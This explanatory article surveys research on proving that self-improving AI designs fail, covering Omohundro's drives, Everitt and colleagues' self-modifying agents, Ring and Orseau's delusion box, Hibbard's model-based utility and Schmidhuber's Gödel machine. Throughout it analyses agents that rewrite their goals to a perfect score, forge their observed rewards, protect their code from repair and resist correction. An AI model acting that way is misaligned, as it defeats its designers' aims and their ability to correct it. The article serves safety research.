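# Proving that designs for self-improving AI would fail before they are built

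## What it means to prove that an unbuilt AI design fails

Some AI safety researchers study systems that nobody has built. They describe a proposed system precisely enough to reason about it, state a requirement that it must meet, and look for a situation in which it would violate that requirement. The description is a *design*, whether or not anyone could build the system. A *failure proof* is an argument from stated assumptions that the system would violate the requirement in at least one case. Other people can check the proof line by line without running a program. In some groups, one person acts as the builder, who proposes and repairs designs, and another acts as the breaker, who looks for ways they fail.

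Many of these designs are for systems that change themselves or build other systems. In the extreme case, usually called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and so on. People who propose such a system usually want some property to survive the whole process. They may want the hundredth version to pursue the aims of the first, or to stop when told to. A failure proof describes a case in which the property is lost.

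### From Good's speculation to the laboratories' own figures

The idea of self-improving AI dates from the 1960s. The British mathematician I. J. Good began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965) with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He meant a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Such a machine could design even better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need to make, he wrote, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*). The subject stayed theoretical for about half a century. In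 *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer recalls Stuart Russell saying in 2020 that researchers were only beginning to understand how to analyse the simplest decision-making systems, let alone machines able to design their successors. Conitzer doubts that they have come much further since, yet companies now pursue recursive self-improvement as a practical goal.

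AI companies report how far they have automated their own research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic announced a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That share was 26% in August, up from below 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" means that a person gives a brief general instruction and keeps watch while the AI does most of the task. Anthropic found no area of its research in which Claude works with full autonomy. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined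 tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

All of these numbers come from the companies themselves. Anthropic compiled its index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic concedes that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. There are few outside checks. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined an earlier Anthropic document in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from staff surveys. The figures support the modest conclusion that AI now does a large part of the work of building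 AI at these companies, and that people still choose most of the goals.

### Why look for the failure on paper

A self-improving system may be hard to correct after a mistake. An error in ordinary software remains as it is until someone repairs it, but when a system builds its own successor, an error in its goals can pass to the successor, which then designs the next one. By then, people may no longer be able to evaluate the systems. Conitzer expects that the speed of the process or the complexity of the judgments could push humans out of the loop even if the AI tries to help them. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges already hesitate to overrule a simple tool in a familiar setting, people would find it harder still to overrule a superhuman system's endorsement of a stronger one. He applies the same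 reasoning to plans to have an AI keep later systems safe. Once people start such a process and withdraw, they can no longer correct the first system if it does not share their aims.

A test shows only how a system behaves at its present level of ability, in situations that its testers thought of. Some flaws depend on options that the system cannot yet find. For example, an agent too weak to disable its off switch will leave the switch alone in every trial, whatever its goals would lead it to do with more ability. A good design and a bad one therefore produce the same test results. A researcher working on paper can suppose that the agent finds the option and work out what it would do.

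These reasons matter less if self-improvement does not go far, and the evidence on that is thin. Conitzer used a single prompt to have a commercial AI system train a language model from scratch, but the resulting model was far weaker than the system that built it. He allows that the whole process may fizzle out. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held the workshop behind its publication *When AI Builds AI*. The experts there disagreed on how likely a dramatic acceleration is, and some regarded AI-assisted research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

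The requirement is also hard to state. Conitzer describes a working group at an event of FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, whose members filled a spreadsheet trying to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. Some entries concerned repairing software vulnerabilities, others concerned deeply understanding how to align advanced systems with human good, and one concerned preventing an AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members were imagining different outcomes. A failure proof avoids this confusion by fixing one requirement in advance, but it covers only that requirement.

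### The vocabulary

The terms below recur in every design. The examples all come from one imaginary water plant.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal | A program reads the water level in a tank and sets the speed of a pump |
| Utility function | A rule that gives each outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as possible in expectation, that is, on average over what might happen | One point for every hour in which the tank stays at least half full |
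| Self-modification | A change that a system makes to its own program, goals or parameters | The program replaces its speed-setting routine with a quicker one |
| Successor | The system that results from a self-modification, or a new system that an AI builds to carry on its work | The program with its new routine, or a second program that it writes for a larger pump |
| Specification | The precise statement of what a system must or must not do | "At every setting, the pump stops within one second of a stop signal" |
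| Formal system | A fixed set of axioms and inference rules in which a machine can check proofs | Two axioms, "the valve is shut" and "if the valve is shut, the flow is zero", with the rule that "A" and "if A then B" together yield "B" |
| Proof | A finite list of statements, each of them an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines under the rules | The two axioms above, followed by "the flow is zero" |

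Research on current systems uses terms more loosely. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use "agent" for a language model that works in a loop with tools and memory. They also insist that "improvement" means nothing until someone names the evaluator that decides what counts as better. Nearly all the papers they survey study systems that improve against a fixed outside standard. They see the main safety stakes in systems that run without human review and also rewrite the standard, but they found little literature on those. Since there are few working examples of such systems to examine, researchers have a further reason to study their designs.

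### One toy design and three kinds of result

Suppose the pump in the water plant has a million settings, numbered from 0 to 999,999. The agent looks for faster versions of its own control program. Before a new version takes over, it must pass a *gate*, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed self-modification. This gate picks 1,000 different settings at random, sends a stop signal at each, and accepts the new version if the pump stops every time. The designer claims every version the gate accepts will obey the stop signal at every setting.

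A *counterexample* is a specific situation, consistent with the assumptions, in which the design does the wrong thing. For example, a version might ignore the stop signal at setting 777,777 and obey it at every other setting. The gate tests one setting in a thousand, so it has a 99.9% chance of missing the bad one and accepting a version that violates the specification. The designer's claim covers every case, so one counterexample disproves it, however rare.

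The counterexample does not show how often the plant would fail. If the operators choose a setting at random each day, the pump reaches the bad one about once in 2,700 years. If the plant steps through the settings in order, one per second, the pump reaches it within twelve days. The problem could be worse if the agent earns points for keeping the tank full, because a version that ignores stop signals may then score higher than one that obeys them, and an agent that searches for high scores will tend to propose the higher-scoring version. The faulty version is the same in all three cases, so estimating the frequency requires facts about the plant and about how the agent searches, which the counterexample does not contain.

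The designer might respond by testing more settings, but an *impossibility theorem* can rule out all such repairs because it covers every design in a class. One such theorem covers all gates that judge a version only by running it at some of the settings and always skip at least one. If such a gate can accept any correct version, it cannot be certain to reject every faulty one. The proof starts with a correct version that the gate accepts and changes it to ignore the stop signal only at a setting the gate skipped in that run. Every trial comes out as before, so the gate accepts the faulty version too. This holds whether the gate tries a thousand settings or 999,999. The theorem does not cover a gate that reads the program text instead of only running the program, so such a gate might avoid the problem.

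The designer can also try all million settings, which takes about eleven and a half days at one trial per second. This allows the designer to prove a *guarantee under assumptions* that every accepted version meets the specification, provided that the pump's response depends only on the setting and that the test equipment works. But a version that counts its stop signals and ignores all of them after the two-millionth would pass every trial and later fail in service. The theorem would still be true, because this version violates the first assumption, but it would not protect the operators. Anyone relying on such a guarantee therefore has to check its assumptions against the actual plant.

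### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers have long published their designs so that others can attack them. In *Schneier's Law*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier explains that anyone, amateur or expert, can create "an algorithm that he himself can't break". He traces the idea to Charles Babbage, who remarked in 1864 that everyone slightly acquainted with deciphering believes he can construct a cipher that nobody else can solve. A designer's failure to break his own scheme is therefore not evidence that it is strong, and a first review by outsiders proves little more. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier describes a client who insisted on designing his own encryption algorithm. Schneier's company broke it in a day. The client repaired it, and the company broke the new version in two days.

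Experts can also propose designs that later fail. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public process to select encryption methods that would withstand quantum computers. One candidate, SIKE, grew out of a scheme that David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed in 2011. Its security rested on the explicit assumption that nobody could feasibly work out a secret map between two elliptic curves from the information that users make public. Quanta Magazine's *'Post-Quantum' Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) reports that Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru refuted this assumption eleven years later. They combined a theorem from 1997 with extra information that the scheme's users must reveal, and broke the weakest version in 62 minutes. Decru had the idea while trying to build on the scheme.

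Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2025) report in *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization Process* that SIKE's designers acknowledged the break, that attempted patches failed or had weaknesses of their own, and that NIST dropped the scheme. Many related schemes were unaffected because their users do not reveal the extra information. The same pattern occurs with AI designs. NIST had encouraged all candidates to supply security proofs from stated assumptions, but such a proof is only as good as its assumptions, and this is also true for AI systems. Confidence in one rival candidate came mostly from its 1978 ancestor having survived decades of attack, and Alagic and colleagues report that recent advances have somewhat weakened even that argument.

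An AI design that nobody has yet refuted deserves the same caution, especially if only its author has tried. In one respect, refuting an AI design is harder than breaking a cryptographic scheme. Castryck and Decru proved that their attack worked by running it on the actual scheme and recovering a key, but nobody can test a self-improving system that exists only on paper. A critic has to argue that the system as described would do the wrong thing, and a defender can always answer that no one would build it quite that way.

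## An agent that can rewrite its own goals

The gate in the water plant checks proposed changes from outside the agent. If a rational agent had its own reasons to leave its goals alone, the designer would not need a gate for that part of the program. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost every advanced system would protect its utility function from modification, because its present goals are better served if its future self shares them. If he is right, the hundredth version of a self-improving system would pursue the same goals as the first without outside enforcement.

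### The argument for goal preservation

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his presentation of the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a mutation or a malicious suggestion gave it the goal of burning books, it would spend the rest of its existence working against everything it had valued. The agent can foresee this and rejects the change because the outcome scores badly by its current goal. Because one edit affects all later behaviour, Omohundro expects such systems to study themselves closely before they change anything.

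The argument assumes that the agent has a utility function. Omohundro supports this by citing a theorem from economics that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can lose resources and get nothing in return. For example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles without improving his position. Omohundro argues that a system that can inspect itself would remove such inconsistencies until it behaved like an agent with a utility function.

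He also doubts that designers could forbid self-modification. A system that cannot edit its own code could build a second program to run the new computation. It could also write an interpreter on top of its code and change the interpreter instead. A designer therefore has to ask which changes the agent would choose if it were free to make any.

Omohundro's verbal argument leaves open whether the agent scores the future by its current utility function or by the one it will have then. It also leaves open whether the agent predicts that a successor with changed goals will act differently. Both details affect the outcome, and the formal model makes them explicit.

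### A model in which actions change the agent

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the usual model of an agent and its environment. At each time step *t*, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which is what the agent then observes. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every possible history of actions and percepts. The utility function *u* gives each step a number between 0 and 1. The agent adds these numbers up, multiplying each successive number by a further factor of γ, a discount between 0 and 1. The highest possible total, from getting 1 at every step, is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

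Everitt and colleagues then add a second part to each action. The first part, such as a chess move, acts on the world, and the second specifies the utility function uₜ₊₁ that the agent will have at the next step. The agent keeps its goals by choosing uₜ₊₁ = uₜ. In another version of the model, the second part specifies the agent's next policy πₜ₊₁, so the agent rewrites its behaviour directly. Both versions deliberately exaggerate the agent's power by letting it make almost any change at any moment. Everitt and colleagues reason that if an agent with all these options makes no harmful change, an agent with fewer options will not either.

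The value of an action is the expected utility of the next step plus the discounted value of everything after it. Everitt and colleagues define three versions of this value. In the table, h′ is the history after the action and its percept, E is the average over the percepts the agent expects, and V(π, h′) is the value of letting policy π act from then on.

| Agent | Value of an action | Utility function that scores the future | Policy that the agent expects to act |
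|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γV(π, h′)] | Whichever one it will have at each later step | Its present policy π |
| Ignorant | E[uₜ(h′) + γV(π, h′)] | Its present one | Its present policy π |
| Realistic | E[uₜ(h′) + γV(πₜ₊₁, h′)] | Its present one | The policy πₜ₊₁ that it will have after the change |

The ignorant and realistic agents use uₜ for every later step, no matter how often the utility function changes. The hedonistic agent uses a new utility function as soon as it adopts one. Everitt and colleagues measure the performance of all three by the original utility function u₁, assuming that u₁ correctly captures what the designer wanted.

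### A game-player that can give itself a perfect score

Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that enters its moves through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it enter a command that changes its utility function to one that always returns 1. Suppose the program plays one game per time step, with utility 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9, so the highest possible total is 10. It wins 60% of its games when it tries, and it can send the command along with its ordinary moves. After the change, its new utility function rates all moves equally, so suppose it plays carelessly and wins only 10%.

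If the program never sends the command, all three formulas give it a value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The formulas differ on the value of sending it:

- The hedonistic agent scores the future by the new utility function, which gives 1 at every step. The total is 10, so it sends the command.
- The ignorant agent scores the future by wins and expects to go on playing as it does now. It gets 0.6 for the present game and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 for the rest. The total is 6, the same as without the command, so it is indifferent.
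- The realistic agent also scores the future by wins, but it predicts that its successor will play carelessly. It gets 0.6 for the present game and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the rest. The total is 1.5, so it does not send the command.

The designer cares about wins, so the change is worth 1.5 to the designer whichever agent makes it. The hedonistic agent computes a value of 10 for the resulting future.

### Why the results hold in general

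For the hedonistic agent, adopting the constant utility function 1 is always optimal. No utility function can return more than 1 at any step, so no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ), and the constant function reaches this value whatever happens in the world. Other choices may also be optimal, since a player certain to win every game would have the same value without the change. After the change, the agent's actions in the world can be arbitrarily bad as measured by u₁. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues consider, the agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and it may be hard for people to stop.

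The ignorant agent assigns equal value to two policies that take the same action in the world but choose different successors. It expects its present policy to make all later decisions in either case, so it expects the same percepts after both, and it scores them with the same utility function. It may therefore choose either successor. The agent has no incentive to change itself, but nothing in its calculation stops it from doing so by accident. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer. They expect this fault in agents whose designers assumed that actions affect only the outside world.

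The proof for the realistic agent is by induction over time steps. The initial policy π₁ is optimal by assumption. Suppose the agent has acted optimally up to time *t* and now considers a successor that would respond worse than π₁ to some percept. The agent gives every percept a probability above zero, so this one bad response makes the expected value of choosing that successor lower than that of keeping π₁. An agent that acts optimally at time *t* therefore does not choose the bad successor, and whichever successor it does choose will also act optimally. The same reasoning applies at every later step. A successor may still contain bad responses to histories that can never occur.

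Everitt and colleagues conclude that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its changes and judges them by its current utility function. Omohundro's argument therefore holds for agents of this kind, but not for every agent that maximises some expected utility. The hedonistic agent, for example, correctly maximises a well-defined quantity and discards its goal as a result.

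The positive result follows partly from the definition. Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", because its value function is the same quantity by which they measure performance. The proof also shows that this performance survives an unlimited series of changes, but it does not explain why an agent would judge its future by its present goals. Rhys Southan raises this question when discussing a paper that criticises Omohundro's kind of argument. According to the paper, instrumental rationality, meaning the choice of good means to one's ends, does not by itself lead an AI to keep its goal. Southan allows that there could be other reasons to expect an AI to keep its goal, and asks whether keeping a goal might be part of what it means to have one. Anyone who answers yes has in effect adopted the realistic value function as the definition of having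 a goal. A designer does not need to settle this question, but does need to make sure that the system computes its values in the realistic way.

### What the positive result assumes

The theorem starts from an agent whose first policy is already optimal. No successor can do better by u₁, so the agent gains nothing from any change. It might switch to a faster program that behaves the same way, but the model does not penalise computing time. The agent therefore poorly represents the self-improving machines that Good described, which change themselves because they can still improve. The result also depends on perfect optimisation, since Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) proved that it fails for agents with bounded rationality.

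The agent must also know which of its actions would change it, and into what. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step, because a real system would have to learn these facts. The model also leaves out changes that people or the environment make to the agent.

A further assumption is *modification independence*. Neither the agent's utility function nor the percepts it expects from the environment can depend on which changes the agent has made to itself. Omohundro had described three unusual cases in which a system would benefit from changing its utility function, and all three break this assumption. In the first, the utility function refers to itself, for example by rewarding time during which the stored utility function has the value zero. In the second, storing the utility function takes so much memory that the system gains by deleting parts it never expects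 to use. In the third, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, an agent deters an opponent by adding a desire for costly revenge to its utility function and showing the opponent the change.

To illustrate the case of threats, suppose that a rival interferes with the chess program's games and lowers its share of wins from 60% to 30%. The rival can read the program's code and would stop if the code committed the program to retaliate. Without a change, the program's value is 0.3 × 10 = 3. If it adds the desire for revenge, it gets 0.3 for the present game and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 afterwards, for a total of 5.7. A realistic agent therefore changes its utility function. It still judges by its original goal, but the environment now responds to its code.

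LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a similar offer. An agent can get the largest reward available to it by making itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action. A utility maximiser accepts. If it was wrong about the offer, it ends up with very little and can no longer act to recover.

Standard learning methods do not meet the theorem's conditions. With Q-learning and SARSA, for example, an agent learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action. Everitt and colleagues point out that this learning is not self-modification in their sense, because a policy covers whole histories, so a program can learn while following a single policy. But the theorem requires a policy that is optimal from the start, and a learner begins with poor estimates and has to try actions whose results it does not know. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as if the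 best-known action will follow. If the action has put a different program in charge, this resembles the ignorant agent's mistake. SARSA uses the action that actually follows, so it can register a bad consequence, but only after the event. If the change has disabled the learning routine, the agent learns nothing from it. Everitt and colleagues also warn that an agent built to optimise the utility of each moment, as in reinforcement learning (training by reward), has the hedonistic agent's incentive to change its goal.

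The realistic agent can be a problem for its designers even when the assumptions hold. Suppose they realise that the chess program should sometimes let a beginner win and offer it a new utility function under which it would win 30% of its games. The new function is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.3 according to u₁, and the old one is worth 6, so the agent resists the correction for the same reason that it refused the perfect score.

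Everitt and colleagues describe two related difficulties. Some designers want an agent to learn what people value. If it learns by replacing u₁ with better versions, a realistic agent will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. Agents also need to explore, for example by occasionally taking a random action, to avoid getting stuck with a wrong picture of the world. Random actions usually lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove the routine that produces them.

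### Agents that forge what they observe

An agent can keep its utility function and still defeat the function's purpose. If the chess program's utility function just returns the reward it receives from the interface, the program can alter the interface so that it always shows a win. Its value is then 10 instead of 6, even for the realistic agent, because u₁ has not changed. Everitt and colleagues state that their theorem does not cover this case.

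Five years earlier, Ring and Orseau (2011) had argued in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* that many kinds of agent would do this. They based their agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. They placed a *delusion box* between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent supplies a program that the box uses to transform the agent's observations, so the agent can let the true observations through or replace them with any others.

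A reinforcement-learning agent, whose utility is the reward it observes, can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Ring and Orseau calculate when it will do so. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent would get a perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. A player that wins 60% of its games reaches this point when it is about 71% sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for P to pass this threshold.

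Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent can use the delusion box, which alters its observations, to forge evidence that it has reached its goal. The agent halves the value of success with every step of delay, so a quick forgery can be attractive even if it is unlikely to work. If the true goal takes ten steps and a forged success takes two, the agent uses the box once it thinks the box has more than a 1 in 256 chance of working. An agent that scores points for predicting its observations programs the box to show something predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as it can, has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world from data it forged.

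Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the environment either leaves the reinforcement-learning agent's program intact or replaces it with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show zero. The original program always forges a reward of 1, so the agent gets full reward for exactly as long as its code survives. Its best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code, and anyone who tries to repair it threatens its reward. Although it forges its reward, the agent still receives the other information from the world and can use it to avoid danger.

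These results are less rigorous than those of Everitt and colleagues. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" supported by "arguments", and they give full proofs only where they can. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. Such an agent would not deceive itself. But its only aim is to learn, so it would not do a job people gave it unless doing so helped it learn.

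### Hibbard's repair

Omohundro had already suggested that designers could avoid such forgery by defining an agent's utility by what happens in the world. A chess robot that instead maximises the number in its win counter can increase the number without winning. However, the robot has no direct access to the world, only to its observations. To get round this, Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that the agent learn a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then compute utility from the state of the model.

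Hibbard compares this with how he thinks about his dogs. He cannot see them but is confident they are in the kitchen, and since he cannot hear them, he believes they are resting. He cares about the dogs as they appear in his picture of the world, and he would avoid anything that made the picture wrong. A film on television changes what he sees, but he knows it is make-believe and does not use it to update his beliefs about the dogs.

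In mathematical terms, the agent takes as its model q₀ the program *q* with the largest value of P(h | q) × ρ(q). Here P(h | q) is the probability that *q* would produce the history *h* observed so far, and ρ(q) is the probability that the agent gave to *q* at the outset, which is higher for shorter programs. The model has internal states, such as the true position on a chessboard, that the agent does not observe directly. If *z* is a possible history of these states, the utility of *h* is

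u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) × u(h, z),

where the sum runs over all possible *z*. The agent thus scores each way the world might be and weights the scores by their probabilities.

In the chess example, suppose the model gives a 60% probability of a win before the result appears. If the program reads the true result, it has a 60% chance of becoming certain that it won and a 40% chance of becoming certain that it did not win, so its expected utility is 0.6. If it forges the result, the model includes the fact that the program wrote the message itself, so the message is not evidence about the game and the expected utility stays at 0.6. Forging also deprives the program of information that might help it win later games. An agent that maximises observed reward would have got 1 from the same forgery.

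The repair requires the designer to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard proposes that the function include specifications, such as descriptions or images of people, that the agent later matches to structures in the model. Until then, a separate training function rewards the agent for learning about its environment. If a specification matches nothing in the model, the agent fails or keeps searching. The method cannot work if the designer knows nothing about the environment. Hibbard expects it to work for agents in the physical world, but he demonstrates it with two simple examples and does not prove that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion.

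Hibbard proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent has an optimal policy that never changes its utility function. Everitt and colleagues found this too weak for safety. The agent could still choose a different policy that ties with that one, and Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, which may damage themselves by accident. Their theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties.

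The defence against forged observations also has a gap. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, show that some utility functions defined on the state of the world directly favour self-delusion. For example, the screen where a chess program reads its results is part of the world, so a utility function that counts the wins shown on the screen is a function of the world's state. The agent maximises it by forging the display. Everitt and Hutter therefore require that utility not depend on the agent's self-delusion. Hibbard told them that his functions differ in spirit from theirs, but they think a similar argument applies to both.

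Hibbard later extended the design to agents that learn what people value. Such an agent could still raise its score by corrupting the source of its rewards, for instance by changing the people whose values it should serve. In his 2015 book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he proposed that the agent evaluate outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at a different time. His *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* addresses the same problem with agents that learn models of how they calculate future value. In the book, Hibbard also discusses how difficult it is to prove ethical properties of AI systems, and suggests that designers instead estimate and minimize the probability of failure.

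## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after a proof

The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues is optimal from the start, so it gains nothing by changing itself. A self-improving system starts with a mediocre program and has to judge whether each rewrite would help. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) sets a very strict standard for that judgment. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 theorems rely on formulas that refer to themselves.

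### The parts of the machine

A Gödel machine runs once, in discrete time steps, until step T. Its memory holds a clock, its software, and its inputs from and outputs to the world. The initial software has two parts. A *problem solver* interacts with the world and can be any existing method, even a poor one. A *proof searcher* runs alongside it and looks for better software. The machine receives rewards as part of its inputs, and its utility is typically the expected sum of all rewards from the present step to T.

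The searcher reasons from axioms that the designer writes into the initial software. Schmidhuber lists six kinds of axiom. The examples apply them to the water plant.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory | "Unless the program jumps, the instruction counter goes up by one" |
| Rewards and costs | What inputs are worth, and what computing and acting cost | "The input '11' from the level sensor adds 3 points" |
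| Environment | How the world may respond to outputs | "While the pump runs, the level rises with a probability of at least 0.95" |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings of bits | "Probabilities of exclusive events add up" |
| Initial state | The contents of the memory at the first step, including the software | "Bits 7 to 9 are 010" |
| Utility | The quantity to maximise | "Utility is the expected total of points until step T" |

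The axioms therefore include a complete description of the software that contains them. This is possible without circularity because a program can include instructions for printing its own text.

The searcher runs many short programs that write proofs. Schmidhuber calls these programs *proof techniques*. A technique can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, which add an axiom, apply an inference rule to earlier lines, or record what some part of the memory currently contains. No technique can insert an invalid line, so once a proof is finished, its logic needs no further check.

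### The statement that permits a rewrite

A technique can also put forward a candidate, a program that would carry out a rewrite. Before the candidate may run, the proof has to end in a statement of this form:

u(switch to the candidate at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁).

When a proof ends this way, a checking routine confirms that t₁ still lies in the future. It then sets a single bit from 0 to 1, waits until t₁, and hands control to the candidate. The initial software has no other way to start a candidate. The candidate may overwrite everything except reserved parts of the hardware such as the clock and the inputs. It can replace the proof searcher, the axioms and even the utility function.

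A machine that does not switch keeps searching, so the value of not switching includes whatever the searcher would find later. Suppose the plant's machine has 1,000 hours left and earns a point for every hour in which the tank is at least half full. Its present software manages this 60% of the time. A candidate would manage it 70% of the time but deletes the proof searcher, so switching to it is worth 700 points. If the machine waits, the searcher will find a 90% program after another 100 hours, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.9 × 900 = 870 points. The statement that switching is worth more than waiting is therefore false, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it, even though the candidate controls the tank better than the present software. A 70% candidate that keeps the searcher and finds the 90% program at the same time is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.9 × 900 = 880 points. The machine may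 switch to that one if it finds the proof.

### The global optimality theorem

According to Schmidhuber's theorem, every rewrite that the machine carries out in this way is "globally optimal", provided that its axioms are consistent, meaning that they never yield a contradiction. By "globally optimal" he means that switching to the candidate has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one. He proves this by comparing switching now with continuing to search, which leaves open every candidate that the searcher might find later. If switching now is better, then no later candidate is worth waiting for.

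Whether a switch counts as globally optimal depends on the machine's current searcher. If that searcher would never find the 90% program, waiting is worth only 600 points, so switching to the 70% program that deletes the searcher counts as globally optimal.

In a piece for Serious Science, Schmidhuber addressed the objection that the required statement seems to concern only the first rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher and so allow a later rewrite to do damage. His answer in the paper is that the utility of switching already includes everything the new software will do, including its own rewrites. A harmful later rewrite would lower that utility, which is the left-hand side of the inequality. The machine therefore needs no second system to supervise its self-improvement. To use this reasoning, however, the machine may have to show that proofs its successor has not yet found can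 be trusted, and Löb's theorem limits how far a formal system can do that.

The same comparison protects the utility function. Schmidhuber points out that the machine would reject a bogus utility function that assigns huge rewards, because it evaluates every change with its current utility function, as the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues does.

### False axioms and unintended goals

The theorem's conclusion requires more than consistent axioms. A formal system is *sound* if it proves only true statements, and a consistent system can be unsound. Suppose the axioms state that the plant's overflow valve opens within one second, while the real valve takes ten. The axioms can contain this error and still be consistent. The searcher can then find a valid proof that running the tank almost full earns more points, and the machine switches to software that floods the plant. Schmidhuber infers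 that switching is better from the fact that the machine has proved it. That inference holds only if the axioms are true wherever the proof relies on them.

Contradictions are even more dangerous, and the machine can run into one by observing its own memory. If the hardware axioms imply that a certain bit is 0, but stray radiation has flipped it to 1, a proof can contain both values. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so the searcher could then "prove" the merit of any candidate, including one that erases the software.

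Schmidhuber's remedy is to attach probabilities to statements about both the hardware and the world. A prediction given a 99% probability can then fail without causing a contradiction. He thinks this may be the most realistic version of the machine, since all physical hardware makes errors. He calls the extension straightforward but does not prove an optimality theorem for it. Other researchers later worked out statistical versions. Probabilities do not help if the axioms rule out the kind of world the machine is actually in.

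Even if the axioms about the world are true, the utility function may not capture what the designer wanted. The machine cannot overwrite its reward inputs directly, but it can act on whatever sends them, much as Ring and Orseau's agent used the delusion box. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which a machine gets the most reward by endlessly repeating one simple action. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, to repeat the action faster. He calls such environments uninteresting, but for a designer who wanted useful work this would be a serious failure, and the rewrite would still be optimal under the theorem.

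### Improvements that have no proof

A machine that acts only on proofs must forgo any change it cannot prove to be an improvement, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that some improvements are of this kind. Suppose that the plant runs forever and all that matters is whether it ever closes. The present software has an even chance of closing it some day. A candidate replacement would close it only if a particular search through all the whole numbers succeeds. For any consistent axioms of the kind the machine uses, there are searches that never succeed although the axioms cannot prove it. If the candidate uses one of these searches, it will never close the plant and is therefore better than the present software. The machine can never make the switch, because a proof that the candidate is better would also prove that the search never succeeds.

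Rejecting an improvement leaves the machine no worse than before, so this does not make it unsafe. A gate is *sound* if it never accepts a change that fails the requirement, and *complete* if it never rejects a change that meets it. With true axioms, Schmidhuber's gate is sound but not complete. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proved that no automatic gate for programs in general can be both.

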